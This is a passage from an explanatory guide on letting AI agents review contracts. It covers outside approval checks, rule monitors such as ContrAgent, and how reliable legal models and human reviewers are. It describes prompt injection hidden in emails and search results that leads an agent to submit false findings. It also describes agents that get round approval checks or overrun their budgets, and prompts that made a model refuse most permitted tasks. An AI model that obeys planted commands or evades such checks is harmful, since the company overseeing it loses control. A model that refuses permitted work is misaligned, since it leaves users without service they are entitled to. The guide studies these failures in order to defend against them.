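A negotiated cap of 18 months' fees would limit the $600,000 claim to $300,000. Under section 276, the supplier still couldn't exclude liability in advance for its own deliberate breaches, and some of those aren't fraud. For example, a supplier that knowingly leaves one customer's payroll unprocessed to finish another's has acted deliberately without deceiving anyone. The playbook permits uncapped liability for fraud but not for other deliberate breaches, so even with a negotiated cap, a manager would have to decide whether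 to accept uncapped liability for those breaches.

### Whether a model knows the local law well enough

Recent results from Japan give suppliers a reason to be careful about skipping the lawyer when a model performs well on the law in question. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) describes an open model specialised in Japanese law that can search the text of more than 8,000 laws. The model passes the multiple-choice section of the bar exam for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

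Shin also tested it on contract review, using 93 clauses from model contracts associated with Japan's patent office. The model had to list the risks for its client, suggest points to negotiate and redraft the clause. A checklist based on the official commentary listed three to six points that a good review should cover.

| Model | Bar exam 2026, out of 175 (pass mark 99) | Checklist points covered in contract review |
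| --- | --- | --- |
| XLaw-JP-27B | 130 | 24.0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 101 | 22.8% |
| Qwen3-Swallow 32B | 82 | 17.3% |
| LLM-jp-4.1 33B | 92 | 16.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 171 | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 5.5 got almost everything right on the exam but covered less than half of the points in contract review. Its review score may be too high, because the same model condensed the commentary into checklists and graded the answers. Shin works for the company behind XLaw, but the low contract-review score doesn't make its product look good.

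In one example, a trademark licence required the licensee to get consent for certain uses. According to the official commentary, misuse by a licensee lets anyone apply to cancel the trademark's registration. XLaw missed this and listed generic concerns such as unclear scope and missing royalties. An agent reviewing the payroll contract could similarly produce a sensible list of liability issues but miss that German law removes the whole cap.

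Giving the model the relevant statutes raised its contract review score only from 24.0% to 24.7%. In a separate test on the Civil Code, an earlier version of the model misjudged about one statement in five even when given the correct article. However, the low review scores reflect more than legal knowledge, since many checklist points concerned business risks for start-ups. A review could also be useful without covering every point.

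Narayanan and Singh (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, tested drafting rather than review. Four small, inexpensive models wrote almost 9,000 clauses, and a panel of three models rated each clause from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (likely to be void or illegal). Prompts about compliance and jurisdiction produced the riskiest clauses, averaging 3.04, compared with 2.01 to 2.66 for the other five subjects. Clauses from prompts specifically about jurisdiction averaged 3.23. One typical fault was a clause that applied "applicable law" without specifying which law.

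These ratings are weaker evidence about any particular country. The study wasn't tied to one legal system, people reviewed only about a tenth of the outputs, and one of the models on the rating panel was also being rated. The result suggests that small models draft worse when a clause has to fit local rules, but it can't establish whether a clause would hold up in Germany.

Neither study gives a model the same contract under several national laws and checks whether its answer changes correctly. The payroll supplier could run a small version of that test by giving the agent clause 12.1 three times, changing only the governing law, and asking which losses the cap covers and why. Lawyers from England, New York and Germany would supply the expected answers. An agent that gave the same reassuring answer each time would fail, even if that answer was right for New York.

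### What an agent may do under an unvalidated law

An agent can still do some work on a contract governed by an unvalidated law. It can extract the parties, dates and amounts, summarise the clauses, compare their wording with the playbook and find connections between them. It can also propose changing clause 18 back to English law, as long as it warns the supplier that this may not displace German rules. It shouldn't approve the contract, state that a clause is enforceable or rewrite the cap to suit German law without a lawyer.

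The agent can also save the German lawyer time by preparing specific questions:

1. Is clause 12.1 a standard term, given that the customer edited other clauses but not this one?
2. If it is ineffective, what wording would preserve as much of the cap as possible?
3. What evidence would show that the parties had negotiated a new cap?
4. Would clause 9(b) make the supplier pay for leaks that it couldn't have prevented?
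5. Would English law avoid these problems, given where the companies are and where the work takes place?

Sales staff may reasonably object that this delays deals too small to justify a lawyer. Suppose a German lawyer charges $12,000 to check the playbook for a year. A supplier that signs 60 German contracts pays $200 for each, which is easy to justify. A supplier that signs only one, worth $6,000, pays twice the contract's value.

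A $6,000 customer would have 1,200 employees at the payroll contract's price of $5 per employee. If each leaked record cost $50, as the previous section assumed, a leak would cost $60,000. That is ten times the annual fee, but a supplier that can survive a $5 million loss could reasonably accept that risk. A manager might decide in advance to accept German law for customers with fewer than a certain number of employees, as long as the rest of the contract meets the playbook.

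That exception also needs a limit on the number of contracts, because a software fault that exposed the records of 100 such customers would cost $6 million. The supplier should record these contracts as accepted under an unvalidated law. If it instead added Germany to the validated list to save time, the agent could approve a contract with a customer that has 40,000 employees on the same basis.

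## Enforcing liability limits and jurisdiction checks

The payroll supplier now has exact rules about which losses may be uncapped and when a law counts as validated. It could put these rules in the agent's standing instructions, or prompt, with lines such as "Never approve a contract with uncapped liability for data loss." The model would usually comply, but the instruction is only more text in its input, and the same model decides whether it has complied.

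An approval check is a fixed program outside the model that a contract must pass before its approval takes effect. The agent reads the contract and submits its findings, and the program compares them with the playbook. This works only if the program alone can approve contracts. An agent that can also accept tracked edits, or email the customer that the terms are agreed, can bypass the check by accident, and the customer may be entitled to rely on the email. The supplier should therefore give the agent an account that can read contracts and draft redlines but can't accept anything.

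### Soft and hard enforcement

*Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026), whose "contracts" are budgets for AI agents rather than legal agreements, draws a similar distinction between soft and hard enforcement of spending limits. It describes two agents that kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. Soft enforcement means telling an agent how much of its budget remains and relying on it to economise, although models often overrun a tight limit. Hard enforcement uses an outside monitor that, after each action, adds up what the agent has used and halts it if the budget is gone.

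In the main experiment, pairs of agents wrote and tested code for 70 programming problems, with and without limits. With limits, the models processed 90% less text. The success rate fell from 60.0% to 52.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. The limited agents received both the reminders and the hard stop, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

In another experiment, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens (the units of text that models process) had used 56,000 before the monitor halted it, because the monitor gets the token count for a request to the model only when the request ends. An overspend of that size costs little, but halting an agent after it has accepted unlimited liability doesn't undo the acceptance, so an approval check has to run before the agent can accept any terms.

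### Comparing prompts with fixed rules

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) presents ContrAgent, a system that intercepts tool calls, the commands an agent uses to act on other systems, and checks them against fixed rules, also called contracts, before they run. A rule can depend on earlier events. For example, an agent may issue a refund only after somebody has approved it, and only up to $42. If a call breaks a rule, ContrAgent can block it, redirect it to a safe alternative or escalate it to a person. It also tells the agent which rule the call broke, so that the agent can correct the call and try again.

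The researchers tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields such as banking and healthcare. Each task has a written procedure that permits or forbids the customer's request. The results below are for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No procedure | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
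| Second model judging each action | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The prompt worked well at preventing forbidden actions, but it also made the model refuse many permitted ones. This got worse as the procedures grew longer, and with ten or more rules in the prompt, the model completed only 18% of the permitted tasks. With a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt blocked only 45% of forbidden tasks, down from 94%, while ContrAgent still blocked 98%. ContrAgent's consistency is useful to a company that expects to change models, because it won't have to rewrite its rules each time.

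Two things make the 98% less convincing. Two of the three researchers work at Sponsio Labs, whose software was the starting point for ContrAgent. The researchers also replayed recorded SOPBench runs from 23 models, and the same rules caught only about 75% of the runs in which an agent had done something forbidden. The figure for Gemini 2.5 Flash was 55%. Xiao and colleagues attribute nearly all of these misses to situations that their rules didn't cover. The payroll supplier's playbook also leaves some situations uncovered, as the half-price renewal clause showed.

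### The approval check in pseudocode

For each contract, the agent fills in a form with the supplier's exposure for each kind of loss (worked out as in the section on unlimited liability), the governing law, the forum and the type of contract. It supports each finding with a quotation. The program turns the form into questions that can be answered yes, no or unknown.

```
CHECK(documents, form, playbook, records, today)
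  reasons = empty list

  for each finding that rests on contract wording:
      if its quotation is not in documents, word for word:
          set the finding to UNKNOWN

  for each kind of loss on the playbook's list, or added by the agent:
      if (may be uncapped OR is capped) is not YES:
          add to reasons
  if (caps on losses that must be capped <= playbook limit) is not YES:
      add to reasons

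  if (forum is on the accepted list) is not YES:
      add to reasons
  if no current record matches the governing law, contract type,
     assumed facts and playbook version:
      add to reasons

  if reasons is empty: APPROVE and store fingerprint(documents)
  otherwise: ESCALATE with reasons

BEFORE SIGNING
  if fingerprint(documents) differs from the stored one:
      cancel the approval
```

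Every test requires a "yes", so "unknown" never passes. This is safer than a database field called "uncapped liability" that defaults to "no", because that default would make a contract nobody has read look acceptable. The program also checks each loss on the playbook's own list, so if the agent doesn't report on leaked data, the answer for that loss is unknown and the program escalates the contract.

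An unknown finding doesn't always block approval, because the test for each loss passes if either of its two conditions is met. When the cap on liability is unknown, the test therefore passes for fraud but not for late payment.

The program compares the validation record with the contract field by field and doesn't ask a model whether Scottish law is close enough to English law.

A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a document. Changing even a comma produces a different code, so any edit cancels the earlier approval. The fingerprint must cover the schedules and a saved copy of any web page that the contract incorporates. Even harmless corrections will require another check, but repeating the check is far better than signing a version that nobody checked.

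### Evidence that a cap exists

A simpler check would approve every contract for which the agent raised no warning, but it could miss deleted clauses. If the customer deleted clauses 12.1 and 12.2, the contract would have no liability cap, and an agent that looks for offending words would find none to flag. The supplier would then accept unlimited liability for every kind of loss. There would also be no warning if the agent failed to open a schedule or stopped halfway through the contract.

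The approval check avoids this by requiring positive evidence of a cap. If the agent can't quote a cap, the answer is unknown. But a quotation can't prove all four conditions for an effective cap.

| Condition | Evidence | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cap covers this loss | Quotation from the cap clause | Model |
| Its amount is fixed | Quotation, and the annual fee | Model, and the supplier's billing records |
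| No other clause lifts it | No single quotation can prove this | Model |
| The governing law upholds it | Validation record | Lawyer |

The third condition is the weakest. In the payroll contract, the agent could quote clause 12.1 as evidence that liability for leaked pay records is capped, and the program would find the quotation in the text. The answer would still be wrong, because clause 12.2 lifts that cap.

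The supplier can make this mistake less likely by having a conventional program list every passage that cites clause 12.1 or contains words such as "liability", "indemnify" and "compensate". The agent must then state whether each passage affects the cap. If it skips one, the answer stays unknown. This would force the agent to consider clause 12.2, though it could still misjudge what the clause does.

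### Running the payroll contract through the check

The supplier's playbook has no position on the forum, so assume the supplier adds the courts of England and New York to it as accepted forums. Assume also that a template clause, which the customer did not change, sends disputes to the English courts. The middle column shows the contract as the customer returned it. The last column shows it after the three redlines from earlier sections, which give clause 12.1 one cap for all claims, limit clause 12.2 to intellectual-property claims, and restore English law in clause 18.

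| Test | Customer's version | After the redlines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late or incorrect pay is capped | Unknown: no lawyer has checked the cap under German law | Yes |
| Leaked pay records are capped | No: clause 12.2 lifts the cap | Yes |
| Intellectual-property claims, fraud, and death or injury may be uncapped | Yes | Yes |
| Caps add up to at most $400,000 | Unknown: each claim may have its own cap | Yes: $200,000 |
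| Forum is accepted | Yes | Yes |
| A current record matches | No: there is none for German law | Yes, until 1 March 2027 |
| Result | Escalate, with four reasons | Approve |

The customer's version fails four of the six tests. The program reports all four failures together, so whoever receives the contract can fix them all at once.

The redlined version passes only if the customer accepts the changes and makes no others, because any further edit would change the fingerprint and the agent would have to read everything again. The validation record assumes certain facts, such as the supplier's insurance, which the program should take from the supplier's own records because the contract may not mention them.

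If the supplier also escalated every new term that the playbook has no position on, clause 9(b) would still go to a person even though the cap now applies to it. To avoid that, the supplier could add a position accepting capped indemnities for breaches of confidentiality.

### The program is exact, but a model supplies its facts

The program always gives the same result for the same form, and an engineer can test every line of it, but it cannot check whether the form is accurate. If the model wrongly reports that the cap covers leaked pay records, and every quotation is genuine, the program will work as designed and approve the contract.

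How much this matters depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a supplier receives 5,000 contracts a year and 4% contain uncapped liability that its playbook forbids.

5,000 × 4% = 200 forbidden contracts

If the model misses 2% of those, four pass the check, and if it misses 22%, 44 pass. The higher rate is realistic for a difficult reading task, since Claude Opus 4.6 missed about 22% of the planted contradictions in Fukui's study when it read each document whole. Even four could be too many. If a software fault leaked the records of all four customers and each lost $2 million, as in the earlier example, the supplier would owe $8 million but could survive a loss of only $5 million.

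Reading a sample of approved contracts is a poor way to discover the problem. If the program approved all 4,800 acceptable contracts and the 44 bad ones, fewer than 1% of its approvals would be wrong. A lawyer who read 100 of them at random would have a 40% chance of finding no bad contracts. Planting forbidden clauses in test contracts and counting how many the model misses is more efficient.

ContrAgent's other experiments show the same division between rules and meaning. In R-Judge, a collection of 571 records of agents at work, it detected 87% of the unsafe records, and 97% of its warnings were correct. Xiao and colleagues say the cases it missed depended on meaning rather than on the order or content of tool calls. In τ²-bench, which tests customer-service agents, an older Claude model completed 25% to 60% of tasks in all four attempts, but never without breaking a rule. In almost every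 completed task, it broke the rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in a single turn. The result was much better without that rule, so a supplier should look at which rules an agent breaks as well as how many.

Contract text comes from the other party, so the agent must treat it as data and never as instructions. ContrAgent's fourth experiment used AgentDojo, in which attackers hide commands in the emails and search results that an agent reads. ContrAgent's rules reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0% to 5.3% in replays of recorded runs from 22 models. Most of the attacks they missed involved no harmful tool call, and some only changed the agent's reply. The approval check has a similar gap, because an agent misled by a hidden command can submit a false form without doing anything the program forbids.

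### Second readings

The supplier could have a second model read each contract and escalate it if either model reports a problem. A forbidden contract would then pass only if both models missed it, so the benefit depends on how often they miss the same contracts. The table assumes each model misses 22% of the 200 forbidden contracts.

| Relation between the two models' mistakes | Missed by both | Forbidden contracts approved |
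| --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated | 4.8% | About 10 |
| The second model misses half of those the first missed | 11% | 22 |
| Identical | 22% | 44 |

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, found that models often make the same legal mistakes. They gave 15 models 305 four-option multiple-choice questions. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, so the vote often overruled a model that was right.

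An approval check should escalate a contract if any model objects, rather than take a majority vote. But adding models also increases the number of escalations. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all were wrong on five, so a rule that accepted only unanimous answers would have settled at most 100 of the 305 questions. Using two models would lead to fewer escalations than using 15, but still more false alarms than using one. If each model wrongly flags 5% of the 4,800 acceptable contracts, and these errors are independent, adding a second model raises the number of needless escalations from 240 to 468.

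Some of the hardest questions in the Colombian test relied on documents that the models hadn't received, and one contained an error. The models may therefore have agreed on some wrong answers because of the questions rather than shared misconceptions. The same can happen in contract review, where two models that haven't received a schedule will probably both miss what it contains.

Buying the second model from a different company doesn't guarantee independence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares many models, including one from Google and one from Writer with no publicly known connection. When both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. Pairs of accurate models also tended to share more of their errors, so a supplier that chooses both models for accuracy may get less independent checks.

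Checking the models' confidence may not reveal these errors either. In an exploratory test in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and several Claude models chose some of the same wrong answers, and each was highly consistent in choosing them. The overlap was measured on only 46 questions and could have been due to chance.

The supplier can measure the overlap between the two models' errors on its own contracts. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) divides the number of cases in which both models give the same wrong answer by the number in which at least one is wrong. Suppose the supplier plants 100 forbidden clauses and each model misses 22, including 15 that both miss. At least one model misses 29 clauses, so the overlap is 15/29, or about 52%.

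15 ÷ (22 + 22 − 15) = 52%

If the misses were unrelated, the models would share only about five, and the result would be about 13%. A result near 52% would mean the second reading is much less useful than the two separate miss rates suggest.

Giving the two models different tasks will probably help more than asking both the same question. One could find the cap for each type of loss, while the other starts from incidents such as a data leak and works out the liability for each. A plain text search for phrases such as "unlimited" and "shall not apply" would miss a lot, but its mistakes would have different causes from a model's.

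### An architecture that both parties could use

So far the supplier has written every rule itself, and the customer can't see whether the supplier's agent follows them. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a wider system called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture. It would register each AI agent to a legally responsible person or company and attach legal documents that define what the agent may do. A component called the legal interlock would check the agent's actions against those documents before the actions took effect. If two companies had a contract about their agents, each company's interlock would apply the same version of its terms.

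The documents can contain two kinds of test. A deterministic clause, such as a spending ceiling or an expiry date, always gives the same result for the same input, so anyone with the record can repeat the test later and confirm it. A semantic clause uses an ordinary legal standard such as reasonableness, and the document names a person, a specified model or a combination of the two to judge it.

A drafter can combine an instruction that requires judgment with a fixed limit enforced in code, without trying to code the whole standard. For example, a payroll supplier might tell its agent to "accept only reasonable liability" and set a ceiling of $400,000. The code would automatically reject a liability cap of $450,000. It would allow a cap of $300,000, but the agent could still refer the clause to a person if that amount seemed unreasonable for a very small customer.

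The interlock can allow an action, deny it, escalate it to a responsible person, or forward it to another system that has the information needed to decide. A machine-learning model can make the verdict stricter, but it can never turn a denial into permission. This is also a good rule for second readings, because another model can then stop a bad approval without being able to create one.

For important actions, the parties can add a conjunction clause. Each interlock named in the clause releases its part of a digital credential only after it allows the action, and the action goes ahead once enough parts are joined. The supplier could use this to require separate approval from its legal and finance systems before it accepts a liability cap above $1 million. The protection would be weaker if both systems relied on the same model's reading of the contract, because a single false finding could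 release both parts.

Nobody has yet shown that the architecture works as a whole. Blycha and colleagues say it prevents particular failures, but they call these statements "design claims" that still need a formal specification and an analysis of possible attacks. They are running simulations on a supercomputer to compare the harm that agents cause with and without the architecture, but the results aren't available. They also haven't published how much delay the interlock adds to each action.

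The closest evidence cited comes from the Flinders Harness, a simpler layer of fixed rules around a model that answers questions for government staff. Its developers scored about 12,600 responses from four leading models, and the harness improved all four. Most of that benefit may have come from checking sources and citations, though the share varied between 39% and 97%. This is encouraging for the general idea of keeping rules outside the model, but the developers recommend the harness only for single answers and exclude agents that take actions, so the result doesn't carry over to approving contracts.

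Blycha and colleagues also warn that the system would be only as good as the drafting of its documents, and that with poor drafting it could do more harm than it prevents. Without waiting for the whole architecture, the payroll supplier can already separate fixed rules from matters of judgement and prevent any model from overruling a refusal, because both steps need only software that it controls.

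## When a person must decide, and who is responsible

The approval check sends a contract to a person whenever a required answer is "no" or "unknown". This protects the payroll supplier only if that person notices what is wrong. Lawyers' time is expensive, so the supplier has to decide which contracts are worth reading.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the chance that a clause is seriously bad and L the loss if it is. Let q be the chance that a reviewer catches the problem, and r the cost of the review. Without a review, the supplier can expect to lose p × L on average. A reviewer prevents a share q of that loss, so the review pays when:

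p × q × L > r

Suppose a review costs $300, the loss would be $2 million, and the reviewer catches 80% of bad clauses. The break-even value of p is:

300 ÷ (0.8 × 2,000,000) = 0.0001875, or about 0.019%

The supplier should therefore pay for the review even if only one contract in 5,000 contains such a clause.

The answer depends heavily on L, the expected loss from a bad clause, because a bad clause does harm only if something goes wrong. If one bad clause in 100 leads to a $2 million claim, L is $20,000 and the break-even p rises to about 1.9%, or one contract in 53. The agent cannot tell from the contract which value of L to use.

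It is also hard to show that p is small. If a lawyer checks n contracts and finds no bad clause, the supplier can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3 ÷ n. To show that p is below 0.019%, the lawyer would have to check about 16,000 contracts and find no bad clause. A supplier with 5,000 contracts a year would need more than three years, and would probably have changed models by then.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) breaks the failures of legal AI into how often they happen, how severe they are and how likely someone is to catch them, which correspond to p, L and q. Existing studies measure how often failures happen for particular tools at particular times, but they don't grade severity or measure detection, so they don't supply L or q.

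Even with perfect estimates, an $8 million loss would still count in the formula as only four times as bad as a $2 million one. The payroll supplier can survive a loss of up to $5 million, so the larger loss would end the business. Suppose an uncapped clause has a 0.1% chance each year of producing an $8 million claim. The expected cost is $8,000 a year, so accepting the clause for an extra $10,000 would seem a good deal. With 100 such customers whose claims were unrelated, the supplier would have a 9.5% chance of ruin in the first year.

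For both reasons, a fixed rule is better for uncapped liability. The supplier should escalate every contract with an uncapped loss that isn't on its permitted list, however small the agent estimates the risk to be. If 200 of its 5,000 contracts contain such a loss, reviewing them costs $60,000 a year. The rule also stops a salesperson from avoiding review by arguing that p is tiny.

The formula remains useful for smaller risks. A $300 review of a clause that could cost at most $3,000 is justified only if such clauses are bad more than 12.5% of the time.

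### What the reviewer should receive

An escalation that reads only "liability issue, please review" forces the lawyer to repeat the agent's work. The example below, with invented job titles, shows what a useful escalation would contain for the payroll contract as the customer returned it.

| Item | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Clauses | The full text of clauses 1, 9, 12.1, 12.2 and 18, with the customer's edits marked |
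| Competing readings | Clause 12.1 sets one cap for all claims, or a separate cap for each claim |
| Exposure | Leaked pay records: uncapped, and about $2 million if 40,000 records cost $50 each. Late pay: unknown under German law |
| Failed checks | Leaked records are uncapped, late pay may be uncapped, the caps may exceed $400,000, and no lawyer has validated German law |
| Person with authority | The finance director for uncapped liability, and the head of legal for the governing law |

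The escalation should also include the three redlines that would fix the contract, because the customer may accept them and make an exception unnecessary.

Naming the right person matters because a human approval can be as mistaken as an agent's. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a standard way to record work shared by people and AI agents. Their invented example is a services agreement that has to go out by 9 p.m. A junior lawyer working with an AI assistant approves a liability cap of 12 months' fees. At 7.30 p.m. a partner notices that the client, Acme Corp, belongs to a group with its own fixed terms. The partner raises the cap to 24 months' fees and adds an uncapped indemnity for intellectual property.

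The record stores the old and new terms, the partner's reason and the policy that required the change. It also marks the override as a change to the decision rather than just the wording. If the firm counts these overrides, it can see where juniors or agents keep approving terms they should have escalated.

The junior's mistake depended on who the client was, not on a misreading of the clause, which looked standard. A program could have checked the client against a list before the junior opened the file. The partner found the mistake only 90 minutes before the deadline, and with a busier partner the original cap would have gone out.

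Shahid and colleagues' sample policy requires a full review of any task marked as critical. Other tasks get a full review if the model's confidence is below 0.70 and a spot check if it is below 0.85. Above that, a person may see only a sample. A model that was confidently wrong about the payroll cap could therefore escape review unless something else had marked the contract as critical. The supplier should let its approval check mark contracts as critical, because that check doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

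The supplier also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. The protocol lets an agent ask a question with a deadline and a default answer, and for a liability question the default should be "not approved". Shahid and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't stop a person from approving a document without reading it.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The $300 calculation assumed that a reviewer catches 80% of bad clauses. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment. In it, 66 law students reviewed court files from debt cases in which the defendant hadn't responded, and checked whether each claim met the legal requirements for a judgment. Half the reviews used an AI assistant that recommended an answer on each requirement and quoted the passages supporting it.

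| Kind of defect | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Should have prevented a judgment | 11 | 73% | 82% |
| Should have reduced the amount | 18 | 61% | 94% |
| Needed an amended claim | 44 | 86% | 89% |

Students with the assistant were also 25.9% faster on the average requirement. They caught most of its mistakes, but sometimes accepted a wrong recommendation on a point that unassisted students got right. These losses were smaller than the gains from using the assistant.

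The results make 80% look plausible under good conditions. The students had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and ten minutes per case, while court staff in Los Angeles average about four minutes. In a sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none for the defects the researchers were checking, although six should have failed. The study can't show that time pressure alone caused this, but a supplier shouldn't assume that a hurried lawyer will do as well as the students.

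There is little direct evidence about practising lawyers, and none of it gives a reliable value of q for contract review. Court filings show that lawyers do miss AI errors. Law Gazette (2026) reports a count of 1,598 cases worldwide by 9 June 2026 in which AI had produced false content, mostly invented case law. An error rate can't be calculated from this count because nobody knows how many filings used AI without such mistakes.

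Warning people to be careful has a limited effect. In a Boston University experiment described by Scientific American, students who were warned that ChatGPT summarises academic sources inaccurately checked those summaries more often, but a similar warning about mathematics made no significant difference. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) reports a survey of 380 Indian law students in which those who had met invented citations said they checked more often. This suggests that people learn from seeing errors, though the students were describing their own behaviour. Written policies can also fail. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams discusses, a lawyer filed invented material even though the firm's policy required independent verification.

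Contracts are probably harder to check than citations. A lawyer can look up a case and find that it doesn't exist, but a clause can be well drafted and still wrong for the deal. Omissions are even harder to catch, because if the agent's report leaves out a problematic clause, the lawyer can find it only by reading the contract.

The supplier can measure q by planting bad clauses in the contracts its reviewers receive. It could also ask reviewers to write down which losses are uncapped before they see the agent's answer. This takes longer, but makes it harder for reviewers to agree with the agent without reading the contract.

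### How false alarms use up reviewers

Suppose again that 200 of the supplier's 5,000 contracts contain forbidden uncapped liability, and that the agent flags 196 of them. Each review takes one hour and costs $300, and the supplier's lawyer has 750 hours a year for reviews. The time available for each escalation depends mostly on how often the agent wrongly flags the 4,800 acceptable contracts.

| Acceptable contracts wrongly flagged | Total escalations | Share with a real problem | Time available for each |
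| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 244 | 80% | 3 hours |
| 5% | 436 | 45% | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| 20% | 1,156 | 17% | 39 minutes |
| 66% | 3,361 | 6% | 13 minutes |

The last row is more plausible than it looks. If an agent runs 21 checks, each wrongly flags 5% of acceptable contracts, and the errors are unrelated, 66% of acceptable contracts will fail at least one check.

1 − 0.95²¹ = 66%

At that rate, the lawyer would have 13 minutes for each escalation and would find nothing seriously wrong in 16 of every 17. A person in that position will start to expect false alarms. If the lawyer's catch rate fell from 80% to 40%, the lawyer would stop about 78 of the 196 bad contracts instead of 157, even though the agent had flagged all 196.

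The supplier can reduce the reviewers' load without ignoring uncapped liability. It can drop checks whose failures cost less than a review, combine all the failures in one contract into a single escalation, and record one decision for wording that keeps recurring. Harvey, a legal-AI company, sells contract agents that store which clauses a team always escalates and which it settles routinely.

### How often agents finish legal work without a mistake

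A sufficiently accurate agent would need less human review. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests how close current systems are to that accuracy on long assignments. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes 1,250 tasks in 24 fields of law. In each task, an agent gets a short instruction and a folder of documents, and has to produce work that a partner or client could review.

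In one task, the agent looks for contracts that the sale of a company could disrupt. It passes only if its work meets all 57 criteria, which cover the facts, the severity of each risk, the sums at stake and the recommended action. Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the economics of the deal.

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports that, under this all-or-nothing grading, every model completed fewer than 10% of the tasks in May 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first with 7.1%, and each task took it about 22 minutes and cost about $51. GPT-5.5 completed 2.1%. Agents did better when they checked a draft and then revised it.

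Later scores are much higher, though differences in the tests prevent an exact comparison.

| Test | Best system | Tasks completed | Criteria met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvey, May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not published |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, late 2026 | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

The second row is from Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), which uses a corrected set of 120 private tasks and an improved agent setup. The third row is from Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, which gives no credit for work containing a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point.

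The last two columns differ largely because an agent completes a task only if it meets every criterion. An agent that met each of 57 criteria 96.3% of the time, with unrelated errors, would complete 12% of tasks. To complete 90%, it would have to meet each criterion about 99.8% of the time.

Neither column measures how safely an agent approves contracts. An agent can fail a task because of a minor omission in a memo, but the supplier's approval check needs only a few facts about caps and governing law. And an agent that meets 96% of the criteria may still have missed the most important one.

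A later extension, described in *Extending Harvey's Legal Agent Bench to In-House Contracting* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026), is closer to the supplier's problem. It adds 500 tasks in which an agent has to accept, negotiate, reject or escalate each point within its authority. In the paper's example, the other side has added uncapped indemnities and changed the governing law to Delaware's, and the agent should escalate the change of law. Because escalation is one of the possible answers, the test could show whether models that tend to accept edits also escalate when they should. Harvey announced the extension without publishing any scores.

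### What lawyers remain responsible for

A lawyer who delegates work to software keeps the professional duties attached to that work. In the United States, the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 (2024) applies the existing duties of competence and supervision to generative AI. Lawyers need a reasonable understanding of what a tool can and can't do, and have to verify its output to a degree that depends on the tool and the task. Managing lawyers must set clear policies and make sure the people they supervise follow them.

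Under the opinion, a lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate doesn't necessarily have to reread the whole set. But a lawyer may not rely on AI alone to give legal advice or negotiate a client's claims. The opinion is guidance, and each state sets its own binding rules. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) lists similar guidance from Texas, California, Michigan and North Carolina. Such guidance makes it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance of AI's limits.

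Williams objects that lawyers can't match their checking to a tool's weaknesses when nobody has measured those weaknesses. A supplier's lawyer can partly answer this by testing the agent on the supplier's own contracts, but the results hold only for that version of the agent and that kind of contract.

Under the Solicitors Regulation Authority's code of conduct, solicitors in England and Wales are accountable for work done through the people they supervise. In 2025 the regulator authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover small debts. Named solicitors remain accountable for what its system produces, and the system takes a step only after the client approves it.

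These duties apply to lawyers. A sales manager who lets an agent approve contracts doesn't answer to a legal regulator, although the company's lawyers may have to explain how they designed or supervised the arrangement.

### Whether the agent's acceptance binds the company

An agent that accepts unlimited liability by mistake can still commit its company. Under section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which almost every US state has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did, and a program and a person can also form one. The federal E-SIGN Act prevents a court from refusing to enforce a contract solely because software helped form it, as long as the software's action is legally attributable to the company.

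General contract and agency law decides that last point. A company gives someone apparent authority when its own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the person can act for it. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of US law, treats a program as a tool of whoever uses it, so an AI agent isn't an "agent" in the legal sense. A court may therefore treat the acceptance as the company's own act, or apply a similar test of what the other side could reasonably believe.

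Suppose the supplier tells customers to settle terms through an email address that its AI agent runs, and then honours 50 deals made that way. A customer who receives the reply "agreed" has good reason to believe the supplier has agreed. The $400,000 limit in the supplier's playbook would be a weak defence, because the customer has never seen it.

The supplier can reduce this risk by telling customers at the start that no terms are final until a named officer signs. It also has to act consistently with that notice, because if it starts work as soon as the agent agrees, its conduct may outweigh the notice.

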